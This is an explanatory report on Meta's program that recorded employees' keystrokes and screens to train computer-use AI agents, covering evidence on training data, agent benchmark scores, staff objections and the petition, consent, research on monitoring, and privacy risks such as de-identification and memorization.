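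Jiang and colleagues found error correction in 89% of the 38 work sessions they analyzed. Their method's descriptions of steps were accurate 79.9% of the time in straightforward stretches, but 66.7% of the time where people were fixing errors. An employee who picks Cambodia by accident produces the same keystrokes as a colleague who is shipping something there. Telling them apart requires knowing the goal, which isn't stated in an office recording.

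Bosworth also plans for agents to learn from the moments when employees step in to correct them. Those recordings would start with the agent's own mistakes, including ones people rarely make, such as repeatedly clicking a button that doesn't work.

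## Whether employee recordings are better than other training data

Mark Zuckerberg defended MCI at a company meeting on April 30, nine days after Meta announced it. He said that AI models "learn from watching really smart people do things", and that Meta's employees were on average significantly more intelligent than "the average set of people that you can get to do tasks", meaning hired contractors. He also said that recording employees would feed "a very large amount of content" into the models. Common Dreams (2026) quotes these remarks from leaked audio, which the labor-focused outlet More Perfect Union published on May 19. IBTimes UK's *Viral Zuckerberg Leaked Audio Adds New Twist to Meta Layoffs* reported that Meta had not publicly confirmed that the audio was authentic, but WIRED later reported the remarks as Zuckerberg's.

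This and Meta's public statements amount to three claims: more skilled people make better demonstrators, models learn more from real work than from assigned tasks, and Meta could record an unusually large amount of real work.

Meta could test the value of the recordings by training two copies of a model, one with them and one without, and giving both the same tasks, but it has not published such a comparison. In May, Common Dreams reported that a new team of about 2,000 employees was set to build AI tools with the data. Meta has not said whether it trained any model on the recordings, as Business Standard noted in September. The available evidence is indirect and comes from other groups' experiments on other people's recordings.

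### Skilled demonstrators

There seems to be no published experiment that compares a technology company's staff with contractors. The closest one compares contractors with an AI agent. Gupta, Wolters and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoWeb*, had crowdworkers and an AI agent carry out tasks on websites from the same instructions, and collected 2,700 trajectories from each. They then trained the same model on each set and tested it on three benchmarks:

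| Benchmark | Trained on crowdworkers | Trained on the AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager (general web tasks) | 35.4% | 53.0% |
| DeepShop (online shopping) | 19.8% | 24.4% |
| Online-Mind2Web (general web tasks) | 9.0% | 16.8% |

The researchers suggest two reasons. People explored more, especially on unfamiliar websites, so their recordings were longer and had more detours. The AI agent also worked from the accessibility tree, where it could read what each button was for even when this wasn't obvious on the screen.

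The detours partly support Zuckerberg's argument. A Meta recruiter who has used the same scheduling system every day for three years probably takes few of them. But that advantage comes from knowing the software, not from unusual intelligence, and a company can also hire contractors who know a particular program well.

An experiment in robotics had the opposite result. *SynthDemo-RL* (2026) compares human demonstrations with computer-generated ones, using the same number of episodes and the same training budget. The robot-control model succeeded 97.7% of the time when trained on human demonstrations and 56.7% when trained on generated ones, even though the generated set contained only successful attempts. Abrupt movements by the artificial teacher that generated the demonstrations may explain a small part of the difference. When the researchers limited its speed and rotation to human levels,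 success on one group of tasks rose from 55.3% to 60.2%, compared with 97.8% for human demonstrations.

The web experiment is more relevant to MCI because controlling a robot is very different from using office software. Both experiments suggest that the choice of demonstrator can matter a great deal, as Zuckerberg assumed. But Meta's employees would have to be better demonstrators than all the alternatives, which now include AI agents as well as contractors.

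### Real work and assigned tasks

Zuckerberg's example doesn't fit MCI very well, because MCI recorded whatever employees were working on. He talked about "having people internally build tools or solve tasks" to teach a model to code. That is assigned work, much like what contractors do, except that Meta's engineers would be doing it.

Published experiments provide little evidence on whether spontaneous work is better, but some vary how closely the training data matches the test. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on Ubuntu recordings did better on Ubuntu tasks, while models trained on Windows and macOS recordings did better on tests on those systems. Each kind of data also improved results on the other kind's tests. By the same logic, recordings of Meta's internal tools would be most useful for agents that operate those tools, the kind Bosworth's memo described, and somewhat less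 useful for a consumer product such as Muse.

Real work also tends to involve long sequences of actions. The trajectories that Lu and colleagues extracted from software tutorial videos averaged 39 steps, about twice as many as OpenCUA's. When they raised the step limit from 20 to 50, the agent trained on these videos improved from 14.1% to 15.8% on OSWorld-Verified, while an agent trained only on shorter human demonstrations stayed at 9.3%. This suggests that training on long recordings helps an agent make use of more steps, although the agent trained on the videos also had far more training data.

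Human recordings can include actions that AI-generated examples leave out. In the data that Gupta and colleagues collected, only the human recordings included scrolling within one part of a page, which is often necessary in a long dropdown menu. A model trained on the human data alone learned to do this, but when the researchers added the much larger set of AI-generated examples, the model almost always scrolled the whole page. A developer who wants a model to learn to use such menus may therefore need to give the relevant human examples extra weight.

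Adding all the human demonstrations to the generated ones barely changed the scores. WebVoyager rose from 67.8% to 68.5%, and Online-Mind2Web fell from 22.0% to 21.4%. The researchers suggest, as one explanation, that the crowdworkers' tasks differed from those in the benchmarks. If so, recordings of real office work could help an office agent more than such tests would show.

### The amount of data

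There is stronger evidence that more demonstrations improve performance. Wang and colleagues' model completed 18.5% of OSWorld tasks when trained on 27,000 demonstrations, but only 9.8% when trained on 7,000. In separate tests on three benchmarks, increasing the number of Ubuntu demonstrations from 3,000 to 10,000 raised average performance by 72%, and increasing the number of Windows and macOS demonstrations from 3,000 to 14,000 raised it by 125%. The 72% and 125% figures are relative gains from low starting points.

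Lu and colleagues ran a similar test with mined videos. They trained on none, half or all of the video data, then on the same human demonstrations. Success rates on OSWorld-Verified were 9.3%, 13.3% and 15.7%, respectively. The first half of the videos added 4.0 percentage points and the second half added 2.4.

Returns diminished much faster in Gupta and colleagues' mixture of mostly generated data. The model scored 44.5% on WebVoyager with 1% of the mixture and 63.2% with 10%, but adding the remaining 90% raised the score only to 68.5%.

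Meta could have collected far more data than any of these groups did. If MCI recorded 10,000 employees and each performed 1,000 clicks, shortcuts and other actions a day, it would have collected 10 million actions a day, about 24 times as many as the OpenCUA dataset contains. Even if these assumptions are several times too high, MCI would have produced more in a few days than the published human datasets contain.

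But much of this would be repetition. Actions recorded from ten thousand people answering email in Gmail are less varied than the same number of actions spread over hundreds of programs. Raw volume also did little for OpenCUA until an AI model wrote an explanation for each step. Doing the same for 10 million actions a day would take a lot of computing, so Meta would probably have had to select a small part of what it recorded. The main advantage of having so much data might then be that Meta could search it for rare situations, such as an unusual menu or a mistake that took several steps to fix.

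### Other sources of data

OpenCUA recruited paid demonstrators through crowdsourcing platforms and annotation companies. They signed consent forms, and reviewers checked every task. The project asked for tasks of more than 15 steps and rejected any with fewer than five, so assigned tasks need not be trivial.

Experts cost more. According to RTÉ, training-data companies reportedly pay lawyers up to $130 an hour and senior executives over $500, mostly for writing questions and judging AI answers. At $130 an hour, a million 15-minute demonstrations would cost $32.5 million, less than 0.03% of Meta's planned capital spending for 2026. Meta could easily afford this, but it might be difficult to find enough experts and think of a million different tasks.

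The contractors whom OpenAI reportedly recruited through Handshake AI upload both the request for each task, such as a manager's instructions, and the finished work. eWeek's *Inside OpenAI's New Experiment* (2026) reports, from documents seen by WIRED, that the stated purpose was to measure OpenAI's models against a human baseline. These files therefore include the stated goal of each task, which MCI's recordings lack, but not the steps the contractors took.

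The contractors have to remove confidential material themselves, with guidance from a ChatGPT tool. Evan Brown, an intellectual property lawyer, told WIRED that OpenAI was taking a great risk by relying on the contractors' judgment. A contractor could break a nondisclosure agreement with a former employer even after removing confidential material from a file.

**Public screen recordings.** Tutorials are plentiful and nobody has to be monitored to get them, but inferring actions from video works poorly for keyboard input. Lu and colleagues tested their detector on 23 hours of video with known actions. It found 76% of the clicks and 80% of the scrolls, but only 8% of the individual key presses. That is a good reason to log real input, but the input doesn't have to come from employees, since a recorder on a paid volunteer's computer captures key presses just as well.

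**Reinforcement learning in simulated software.** The agent practices in a copy of a program, a checker tests the result, and training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that several specialized computer-use models have used large numbers of generated environments of this kind. This method requires no demonstrations, but the agent must sometimes succeed by chance, or there is nothing to reinforce. At a 1% success rate, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of including at least one success, but if the rate is zero, more attempts don't help. Demonstrations are useful for getting such an agent to succeed some of the time.

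| Source | Cost | Realism | Labels | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee recordings | No extra wages, but heavy processing | Real work, with interruptions | Exact input; no stated goal or result | High risk for staff and their correspondents |
| Paid demonstrators | Wages and checking | Assigned tasks in real software | Exact input, goal and checked result | Consent, and control over what to show |
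| Uploaded work files | Payments to contractors; legal risk | Real finished work | Goal and result; no steps | Contractors must remove secrets |
| Public screen recordings | Mostly computing | Real software, but often rehearsed | Estimated input; goal often in the title | Already public |
| Simulated software | Computing, and building the copies and checkers | Limited by the quality of the copy | Automatic check of the result | Little personal data needed |

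In this comparison, employee recordings are strongest on realism and volume and weakest on privacy. Paid demonstrators provide better labels with far fewer privacy problems, and Meta could easily afford them. The best argument for MCI is therefore narrower than Zuckerberg's. MCI could capture tasks that nobody would think to assign, in internal software that outsiders can't use.

### How well agents use computers in late 2026

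In September 2026, Aggarwal and colleagues compared recent agents on representative samples of OSWorld (50 tasks) and OSWorld 2.0 (52 tasks). OSWorld 2.0 is newer and has much longer tasks. The table gives each model's best score across the settings tested. Scores include partial credit.

| Model | Developer | OSWorld | OSWorld 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 91.6% | 76.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 91.6% | 60.2% |
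| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 91.6% | 52.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 77.6% | 34.0% |

All four models, including Meta's, scored above the human reference score of 72.4% for the original OSWorld. The comparison is slightly inexact because people attempted the full benchmark. The researchers tested Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0 only at a low reasoning setting, so it might do better with more reasoning.

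Neither benchmark scores the use of dropdown menus or keyboard shortcuts separately, but an agent that had serious trouble with them could hardly score above 90% on ordinary desktop tasks. Some runs also show agents using shortcuts well. In one spreadsheet task, GPT-6 Astra selected a column of cells, entered a formula and filled them all at once with Alt+Enter, finishing in 40 seconds. In another run of the same task, it entered formulas for successive rows and went back to a paste menu, which took 97 seconds. Both runs succeeded, so the remaining problem there was choosing the efficient method consistently.

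By September, the leading models had mostly overcome the weakness Meta described in April, at least in tasks like these. Meta's own model was further behind, especially on long tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 488 actions per task at the setting where it scored 34.0%, compared with 194 for GPT-6 Astra at its best setting. The difference could be due to poor planning just as well as to clumsy use of menus.

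The OSWorld scores of Meta's successive models are not evidence for or against MCI, because it is unknown whether any of the models trained on the recordings. At their highest reasoning setting, Muse Spark 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 scored 79.6%, 69.6% and 77.6%.

It is also unclear how the other companies caught up. There is no public evidence that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic ran a program like MCI, but they disclose little about their training data. Chen Avnery, an adviser on AI governance quoted by Common Dreams, said that "every company is training AI on their employees" and that Meta had merely admitted it. The article gives no evidence for the claim.

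In open research, Gupta and colleagues got almost all of their model's performance from generated examples, without any employee recordings. But most of those examples came from an agent built on Google's Gemini, which Google may have trained on human recordings. Their finished model scored below the Gemini agent on all four benchmarks they used. Its smaller size probably explains part of the gap, but a company that trains mainly on examples from a competitor's agent may find it hard to overtake that competitor.

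Human recordings may still contain behavior that agents lack. In *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction*, Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues (2026) developed a way to label recordings at several levels, from single key presses to overall goals. They found that agents resembled people more in their general methods than in their individual actions, and that agents did less to correct mistakes, look for help or recover from problems. This may be partly because the agents made fewer mistakes. But if agents really are worse at recovering, recordings of months of ordinary work would give them many examples to learn from.

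### Employees who change how they work

Those examples are useful only if employees behave normally while the software is running. An anonymous source in LeadDev's *Meta is watching workers’ clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026) predicted that employees would feel uncomfortable and "use other devices for most of the real computer usage" that Meta wanted to capture.

If employees moved some of their work to other devices, they would be most likely to move difficult conversations, half-formed ideas and anything involving pay or health. The scaling results suggest that Meta could lose a random fifth of its very large dataset with little effect, but this loss would not be random. An agent trained on the remaining recordings might be able to book a meeting room but have few examples of how a manager handles a complaint. Recording more employees would not fix this if they all hid the same kinds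 of work.

Switching devices can also make the remaining recordings less useful for training. If an employee looks up a customer's account number on her phone and types it into a form on her laptop, the recording shows her entering the number but not where she found it. A model trained on many such examples could learn to fill in a plausible number instead of looking up the right one.

Employees who keep using the laptop might behave differently too. Someone who feels watched may avoid searching for basic instructions or trying three menus in a row to find a setting. Employees would then look more skilled in the recordings, but the data would lack the examples most needed to train agents, which show people seeking help and recovering from mistakes. LeadDev also raised the possibility that workers would deliberately sabotage the data, although it cited no case of this at Meta.

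There are no published figures on how many Meta employees changed their habits, so the size of these effects is unknown. Meta has indicated that it would make participation optional if MCI resumed. That would give people less reason to hide their work, but the recordings would come only from those who agreed to take part, who might have quite different jobs from those who refused.

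## Staff objections, the petition and the limited right to pause

At first, Meta did not let most of its US employees opt out of the recording. In the week of the announcement, one employee asked if there was a way to do so. "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop," Bosworth replied, in one of several internal exchanges that Platformer obtained. Platformer noted that employees could technically avoid the software by moving to Europe.

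Employees can follow Bosworth's advice to keep personal email off work computers, since MCI did not run on phones. The advice helps less with private matters that employees have to handle through their employer. Business Standard lists passwords, immigration documents and credit card details among the information staff feared the software would record. An engineer on a work visa may need to send the company's lawyers a passport scan, and someone claiming travel expenses may need to open a card statement, both of which are hard to do without a work laptop.

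One engineer's protest post reached nearly 20,000 coworkers, according to Futurism, which cited WIRED. The engineer wrote that having a screen scraped "feels like an invasion of my privacy", and called this the selfish objection. The post also objected to a world "where humans — employees or otherwise — are exploited for their training data". Better filtering of private content could address the privacy objection but not the one about exploitation.

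### The petition's case

*Petition against the Model Capability Initiative* is an open letter from staff to Zuckerberg and Meta's leadership. The signatories ask Meta to commit to not collecting computer-use data from employees, contract workers or interns to train AI models. They want the collection to stop completely, so better safeguards would not have met their demand.

They object mainly to the lack of consent. They write that companies should not "exploit their employees by nonconsensually extracting their data", and complain that leaders announced MCI only in a group with a limited audience. Bosworth's reply confirms that employees had no formal right to refuse.

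The petitioners also consider it "inevitable" that the software will collect Social Security numbers, health information and other confidential data. Meta's question-and-answer document and June security notice partly confirm this, since they mention emails and private conversations. There is no public confirmation that the recordings contained Social Security numbers or medical details, but software that takes images of an open inbox would almost certainly capture some eventually.

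The petitioners also say that employees asked which privacy reviews Meta had conducted, including the "people data reviews" it requires before anyone processes employee data, and received no completed ones. Bosworth told staff that the project had completed a privacy review. Both accounts could be true, because Meta could have completed a review without showing it to employees. Nobody outside Meta can check whether a people data review took place.

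The petitioners point to two earlier security failures, citing the BBC and The Guardian. In 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission fined Meta €91 million for storing users' passwords in plain text. In March 2026 an employee followed faulty instructions from an AI agent and exposed sensitive user data to other employees. Both cases involved data about users rather than staff, so they are evidence of how carefully Meta handles data in general. The March incident is closer to the risk that MCI created, because the data was exposed to people inside Meta.

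The petitioners' last charge is that executives had a "selective opt-out", which they take as a sign that leaders had little confidence in their own safeguards. This remains an allegation, and there could be an innocent reason for an opt-out, since an executive's screen may show unannounced financial results or a planned acquisition. But that reason would also imply that Meta did not trust the software to leave out sensitive material. heise described Meta as expanding "existing exceptions" in June, which suggests that some people already had exemptions when Bosworth was telling staff there was no opt-out. It is unclear who they were.

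### Flyers, signatures and the fear of signing

On May 12, employees left flyers promoting the petition in meeting rooms, on vending machines and on top of toilet paper dispensers, according to RTÉ's *Meta employees launch protest against mouse-tracking tech at US offices*. The flyers appeared in at least five US offices, according to *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push* (Bansal, 2026). They began, "Don't want to work at the Employee Data Extraction Factory?" The organizers also cited the National Labor Relations Act, the US law that protects workers who organize. When Reuters asked for comment, Stone referred its reporters to Meta's earlier statement about the program.

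The petition gained signatures quickly at first. It had more than 1,000 on May 20, eight days after the flyers appeared, according to *Meta begins laying off 8,000 employees amid A.I. transformation* (2026), a New York Times article republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer. On June 3, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) cited the BBC's count of more than 1,500. Bansal reported over 1,600 on June 17, and Business Standard reported more than 1,800 on September 15.

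These are the figures' publication dates, and the petition may have reached them earlier. WIRED, for example, placed the 1,600 signatures in May. After the suspension, Turner wrote in *Meta Pauses AI Training Scheme Over Employee Data Access* that nearly 2,000 workers had reportedly opposed the program, possibly rounding up from 1,800. If the published dates are roughly right, the petition gained about 500 names in the two weeks before June 3 and about 100 in the two weeks after. Growth may have slowed because Meta's June 2 concessions satisfied some people, or because most of those willing to sign had already done so.

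The Next Web's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026) gives Meta's worldwide headcount before the May layoffs as 78,865, so the 1,800 signatures equal about 2% of it. The share was probably higher among the US staff whom MCI covered, but these counts cannot be reliably converted into a share of the US workforce because Meta's US headcount is not available.

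The signature count is also an imperfect measure of opposition, because signing was risky. The petition was on a public website, which To Vima identified from the flyers, and it listed signatories by name and job title. Most of the names near the top belong to software engineers, and the others include a product designer, a research scientist and a health and safety lead. Eight employees who described the flyers to The New York Times would not give their names for fear of retaliation. Mack Ward, a Meta software engineer, urged colleagues to sign in an internal post that more than 2,000 people liked. At about that time, the petition had just over 1,000 signatures. Liking a post takes less effort than signing a petition, but the gap is also consistent with many sympathizers being afraid to sign.

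In Britain, Meta employees began a union drive with United Tech and Allied Workers, a branch of the Communication Workers Union. MCI did not run on their computers, and their grievances included the layoffs. One London organizer told Bansal that colleagues used to see their situation as "high pay, chance of layoff, fair deal, I'll take it". The organizer said "invasive monitoring" and the work of training AI models helped change their minds. By mid-June, hundreds had signed up.

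### The memo of June 2

Stephane Kasriel, the Meta Superintelligence Labs vice president, announced the changes to staff six weeks after the program began. "We have heard your concerns about personal data on work devices, battery life," he wrote, adding that employees had also wanted more control over when the software recorded them. He said Meta remained confident in the privacy protections in place at launch (Paul, 2026, *Exclusive-Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns*).

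Employees could now pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. The purpose, as quoted by heise, was to let people "catch up on something personal", after which recording would resume automatically. Two people familiar with the change gave WIRED the example of scheduling a personal appointment.

The pause suits short tasks that an employee can anticipate, such as booking a doctor's appointment. But if a colleague messages her unexpectedly to explain a sudden absence, the message is already on her screen by the time she knows it is private, and the colleague has no way to pause the recording on the employee's laptop.

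The automatic restart makes longer tasks risky. A video appointment with a therapist might last 50 minutes, and unless the employee remembers to pause again, the software could start recording during the last 20. Keeping the recorder off until the user turned it back on would avoid this, but Meta would lose data whenever someone forgot to do so.

It is also unclear how often employees could pause. If Meta allowed unlimited pauses in a row, an employee could avoid recording all day by pausing again every half hour. If Meta limited or logged pauses, employees might hesitate to use them for fear of drawing attention.

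Employees could also apply to leave the program altogether if they regularly handled sensitive information or had bandwidth or charging problems, according to *Meta is scaling back its employee keystroke-tracking program after worker backlash* (Tolomia, 2026), which drew on Engadget.

The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked* reported that Kasriel had not explained the criteria for approval. The accounts are compatible, because Meta could name groups who may apply without explaining how it would judge their applications. Employees whose only objection was to Meta training AI on their work did not belong to any of these groups.

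The exemption for sensitive information is also limited, because it depends on the employee's job. A recruiter who reads applicants' files all day would seem to qualify, but employees had worried mainly about their own medical, financial and immigration details, which can appear on anyone's screen.

Meta changed the software to reduce the battery drain that employees had complained about, but there are no published measurements of how much this helped. Employees concerned about heavy internet use could reportedly apply for an exemption. No account of the memo mentions a reduction in the data the software uploaded, so an employee with a monthly data cap at home may have been no better off.

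The switch from exact words to summaries could keep a typed password out of the data, but a summary such as "wrote to manager about surgery" could still reveal the subject of a private message. None of the reported changes involved deleting what the software had recorded over the previous six weeks.

The organizers rejected the changes. Business Standard reported that they demanded Zuckerberg and his team "scrap MCI entirely, immediately, forever". The petition had also asked Meta to end the collection, not to add a pause button. The Next Web concluded that Meta saw the opposition as a communication problem rather than a substantive one. That seems slightly unfair, because Kasriel's team did change the software. But recording stayed on by default, and most employees still could not refuse it permanently.

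### The dispute over consent

Meta has not published a full argument for recording employees without their agreement, but Bosworth's replies rely on the familiar argument that the company owns the laptops, pays for the hours and owns the work. It already reuses that work without asking, for example when engineers copy code from one product into another. Employees who want privacy can use their own phones. Zuckerberg said at the April 30 meeting that Meta was not using the data for "surveillance, or performance track[ing]", according to Tolomia. If so, an employee loses little when a model learns from her clicks, and asking each person's permission would mostly add delay.

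The weak point in this argument is what counts as the work. An employer that owns a finished report doesn't obviously own a record of how its author wrote it, including her abandoned drafts and her searches for things she felt she should have known. Meta wanted the recordings because they contain something the finished work lacks, so its claim to that work doesn't automatically extend to them. The laptop argument also doesn't cover people who write to Meta's employees from their own computers.

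Opponents make two arguments of different strength. One is that people who fear for their jobs cannot freely agree. When the software arrived, Meta was about to lay off around 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. Bosworth acknowledged at a staff meeting in May that "a tremendous number of employees" were anxious about their futures, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Emily Mazo, a Columbia University researcher who studies collective action by tech workers, told Bansal that they feel "much more precarious now than they did five or ten years ago". A pop-up asked each employee to enable MCI, but many feared for their jobs and none were allowed to opt out, so a click is poor evidence of agreement.

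But fear of layoffs makes consent less reliable, not worthless. If needing a job invalidated consent, nearly every term of employment would be invalid, since people accept salaries, working hours and office locations partly for that reason. Meta's engineers also have more bargaining power than most workers.

The argument that employees never agreed to this use is harder to answer. Someone who joined Meta in 2020 could have expected the company to monitor her laptop for security, but hardly to train an AI agent on her keystrokes, with the stated aim that agents would "primarily do the work". Meta introduced that use after she took the job, and she could refuse only by leaving. A general monitoring clause in her contract might make the recording lawful, but it would not show that she had understood and accepted this purpose.

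Neither side disputes that Meta may monitor its laptops for some purposes or pay people to record demonstrations. They disagree about whether Meta must ask before turning ordinary work into training data. Making MCI optional, as Meta has indicated it would do if the program resumed, would address much of the objection, but employees who fear more layoffs might still take part just to look cooperative if managers could see who had joined. Hiding that choice from managers would help, but it would not protect outsiders whose messages appear on a participant's screen.

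### Research on the effects of monitoring

One staff member told the BBC that the program felt "very dystopian", as Tolomia reported. There are no published measurements of how MCI affected stress or performance at Meta, but psychologists have studied electronic monitoring in other workplaces for decades. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 70 independent samples in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive work behavior*. They report the effects as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one:

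| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring |
|---|---|
| Stress | 0.11 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
| Counterproductive behavior, such as breaking rules | 0.09 |
| Performance | −0.01 |

These effects are small. A correlation of 0.11 means that monitoring accounts for about 1% of the variation in stress. If half of a large group were monitored, a randomly chosen monitored worker would be more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if monitoring made no difference. However, the effect may be larger for some people than the average suggests, and even a small effect matters more when a company monitors tens of thousands of employees.

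Ravid and colleagues (2022) reached similar conclusions in *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, which covered 94 samples with 23,461 participants. They found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, but it raised stress whatever form it took. Workers had better attitudes where employers monitored more openly and less invasively. MCI was invasive because it recorded keystrokes and screens. Meta did somewhat better on openness by announcing the program, although employees had to search log files for details it had left out.

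The evidence on trust is weaker. *Electronic monitoring and surveillance in the workplace* (Holland, Cooper and Hecker, 2015) surveyed 500 Australian employees and found that those under more monitoring trusted management less. The link appeared only among manual workers, so it is a weak basis for predictions about software engineers. The survey also cannot show whether monitoring reduces trust or whether distrustful managers monitor more.

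Most of this research concerns employers who use monitoring to judge their workers, which Meta said it was not doing. MCI may have caused less stress than ordinary monitoring if employees believed Meta, or more if they saw the program as training their replacements.

In *Effects of electronic performance monitoring on personal control, task satisfaction, and task performance*, Stanton and Barnes-Farrell (1996) had people do computer work in a simulated office and let some of them delay or prevent the monitoring. Those people felt more in control and did the work better. Even a limited ability to pause recording may therefore have made work more tolerable for Meta's employees, and the company could have offered it from the start without losing much data.

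## The privacy safeguards and the data exposure of June 2026

The pause button gave employees some control over what MCI recorded, but once a recording had left the laptop, its safety depended on Meta. Malwarebytes' *Meta pauses controversial employee-tracking program after security review* (2026) calls keystroke and screenshot data "high-risk by design" because it often contains secrets, and argues that a company has to manage that risk for as long as it keeps the data.

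To protect such data, companies usually collect less of it, filter out secrets, separate the rest from people's names, encrypt it, restrict who can open it, and delete it when they no longer need it. Each protection limits the damage if another fails. For example, badly set permissions can't expose a password that the software never recorded.

### Collecting less

Meta limited the recording to company computers and to more than 200 approved apps and websites. There is no sign that it limited the hours of recording. Until June, the software on most employees' laptops recorded whenever they used an approved app.

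In an interview filmed in late June, Bosworth said the program had been gathering too much similar data. "Variance is far more important than a high volume of the same thing," he told Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, according to The Next Web. His comments suggest that Meta could have managed with much less data.

If he is right, Meta could have recorded each employee for one hour a week instead of forty. With 10,000 employees, that would still have produced 10,000 hours of recordings a week, and Meta would have collected about 97% less private material from each person. It would have recorded fewer rare events, such as an unusual error and its repair, but it could have chosen the hours to cover as many different tasks as possible.

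### Filtering out secrets

One employee recalled in June that staff had been promised "aggressive filtering" before Meta used the data, according to Allwork.Space's *Meta Pauses Employee Activity Tracking Program Over Data Security Concerns* (2026). Meta has not published what the filter looked for or where it ran. A filter on the laptop can remove a secret before it reaches the company's servers, but if the filter runs after the upload, an unfiltered copy exists at least temporarily.

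Software can detect some sensitive data by its format. A Social Security number has nine digits, usually in a fixed pattern, and a credit card number includes a check digit that software can verify. Passwords are harder to detect because they have no standard form. A message such as "my scan is on Thursday" is also hard to detect because it reveals something about the sender's health without containing a name or number. With screen images, the filter has to extract the text before it can check it.

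Medical records provide some of the best evidence on how much automatic filters miss, because hospitals have to remove patients' details before sharing notes with researchers. *De-identification of patient notes with recurrent neural networks* (Dernoncourt, Lee and colleagues, 2017) describes a model trained to find names, dates, addresses and similar details. The model found 97.4% of them in one collection of notes and 99.3% in another. At those rates, it would miss about 26,000 or 7,500 of every million details.

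Filtering was probably harder for MCI than in the study. The study's model worked on typed notes similar to those it had trained on, whereas office recordings mix chat, code, spreadsheets and half-finished sentences. Filters have improved since 2017 and are easy to get. In the week Meta announced MCI, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that anyone can download to find and remove personal information, as Platformer noted. But even a filter that catches 99.9% of personal details would miss a thousand in every million.

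Stricter filtering also damages the training data. A filter that treats place names as personal information would delete "Canada" from a recording of someone choosing a country in a shipping form, which would remove the action the agent was supposed to learn.

The change Meta announced on June 2, from exact words to summaries, could protect privacy better than a filter because it would discard most of the text. There is no public evidence that Meta also converted its earlier recordings.

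### What "dissociated" could mean

Meta told staff in its question-and-answer document that it would "dissociate" MCI data from information identifying the employee. Meta said it therefore could not look up or delete one person's data, Allwork.Space reported.

A company can remove names from recordings in two main ways. It can replace each name with a random code and store the list matching codes to names separately, so anyone with the list can still find a person's recordings. Or it can delete the names without assigning codes, which leaves no list for looking people up. Meta said it couldn't look anyone up, which suggests it used the second method or discarded the list, but it isn't clear from the published passages which.

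Both methods remove the label on a recording but leave its contents unchanged, and the contents can still identify the employee. Gmail and Google Chat, two of the approved apps, usually display the account holder's picture or initials in a corner of the screen. People sign their emails, and their colleagues address them by name. Code changes can identify their authors too.

"Dissociated" data can still be easy to connect to a person. The records exposed in June reportedly included private conversations and performance data, which often name the people they concern. An employee with access to the tables might have been able to find a colleague's records just by searching for the colleague's name. Meta may well have had no index of recordings by employee, but that protects employees much less than removing everything that identifies them.

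Removing all the names would still leave each person's typing patterns in the data. People differ in how long they hold each key and how long they take to reach the next one. In *TypeNet*, Acien, Morales and colleagues (2021) trained a model to judge from these timings whether two samples of typing came from the same person. On ordinary keyboards, its equal error rate was 2.2%, meaning that at one setting it wrongly accepted 2.2% of impostors and wrongly rejected 2.2% of genuine matches.

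That is accurate enough to confirm a suspicion but not to pick one employee out of a large company. If someone compared an unlabeled recording with typing samples from 10,000 employees, a 2.2% error rate would produce about 220 false matches, usually along with the right one. Combining the result with the person's team or working hours could narrow the list to a few names. Longer recordings would also help, and MCI could have collected months of typing from the same people.

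Mouse movements also vary from person to person, though the evidence is thinner. In *User re-authentication via mouse movements* (2004), Pusara and Brodley told eleven users apart with a false alarm rate of 0.43% and a miss rate of 1.75%. They cautioned that mouse movements alone were not enough for a complete system. With only eleven users, the study is weak evidence of how well the method would work on a workforce of tens of thousands.

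Whether either method would work on MCI's data depends on details that Meta hasn't disclosed. Typing analysis needs the precise time of each key press, and preferably of each release, as well as a sample known to be the person's own typing. Summaries of the data would leave out these timings. A curious coworker would have had little reason to go to this trouble, because the names in the conversations were a far easier clue. Typing patterns matter more for Meta's claim that the data could not be traced to individuals, because they could remain even after a filter removed all identifying text.

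### Deletion and what a model may repeat

No published account gives a date by which Meta would delete the recordings. Meta said it could not delete one person's data, but it could still delete everyone's after a fixed period, such as 90 days, because that would not require identifying whose data was whose. Malwarebytes considers such limits essential because a leak does more damage when data is stored for a long time.

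Data gets harder to delete once people start working with it. An engineer may make a cleaned-up copy, a researcher may take a sample from that copy, and an automatic process may back up both. Deleting the original leaves these copies in place, and the company needs a record of them to delete them too.

A trained model is harder still to clean up, because it can store pieces of its training data in its parameters. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They generated 600,000 samples with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, used several tests to pick 1,800 that looked memorized, and confirmed that 604 contained text copied from the training data. Of these, 46 contained names of individuals outside news stories, and 32 contained contact details such as phone numbers or email addresses.

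The researchers could confirm copied text in only about 0.1% of the model's output, but that text included some people's phone numbers.

Language models are much more likely to copy text that is repeated in their training data. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks*, found that models produced a sequence that appeared ten times in the data about a thousand times as often as one that appeared once. Office work is full of repetition, and someone who types the same password every working day for two months enters it about 40 times. Macs can block other programs from reading keystrokes in a password field, but that doesn't protect a password pasted into a chat. Removing duplicates before training would reduce the risk, and by Bosworth's account the duplicates were of little use.

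The type of training also affects what the model learns to reproduce. Behavior cloning directly trains the model to reproduce text that the employee typed, but not an email from someone else that appears only in the image the model receives. If another AI model writes an explanation for each step and quotes the email, however, the agent is trained to reproduce that quote too, because the explanation is part of the output it learns to produce.

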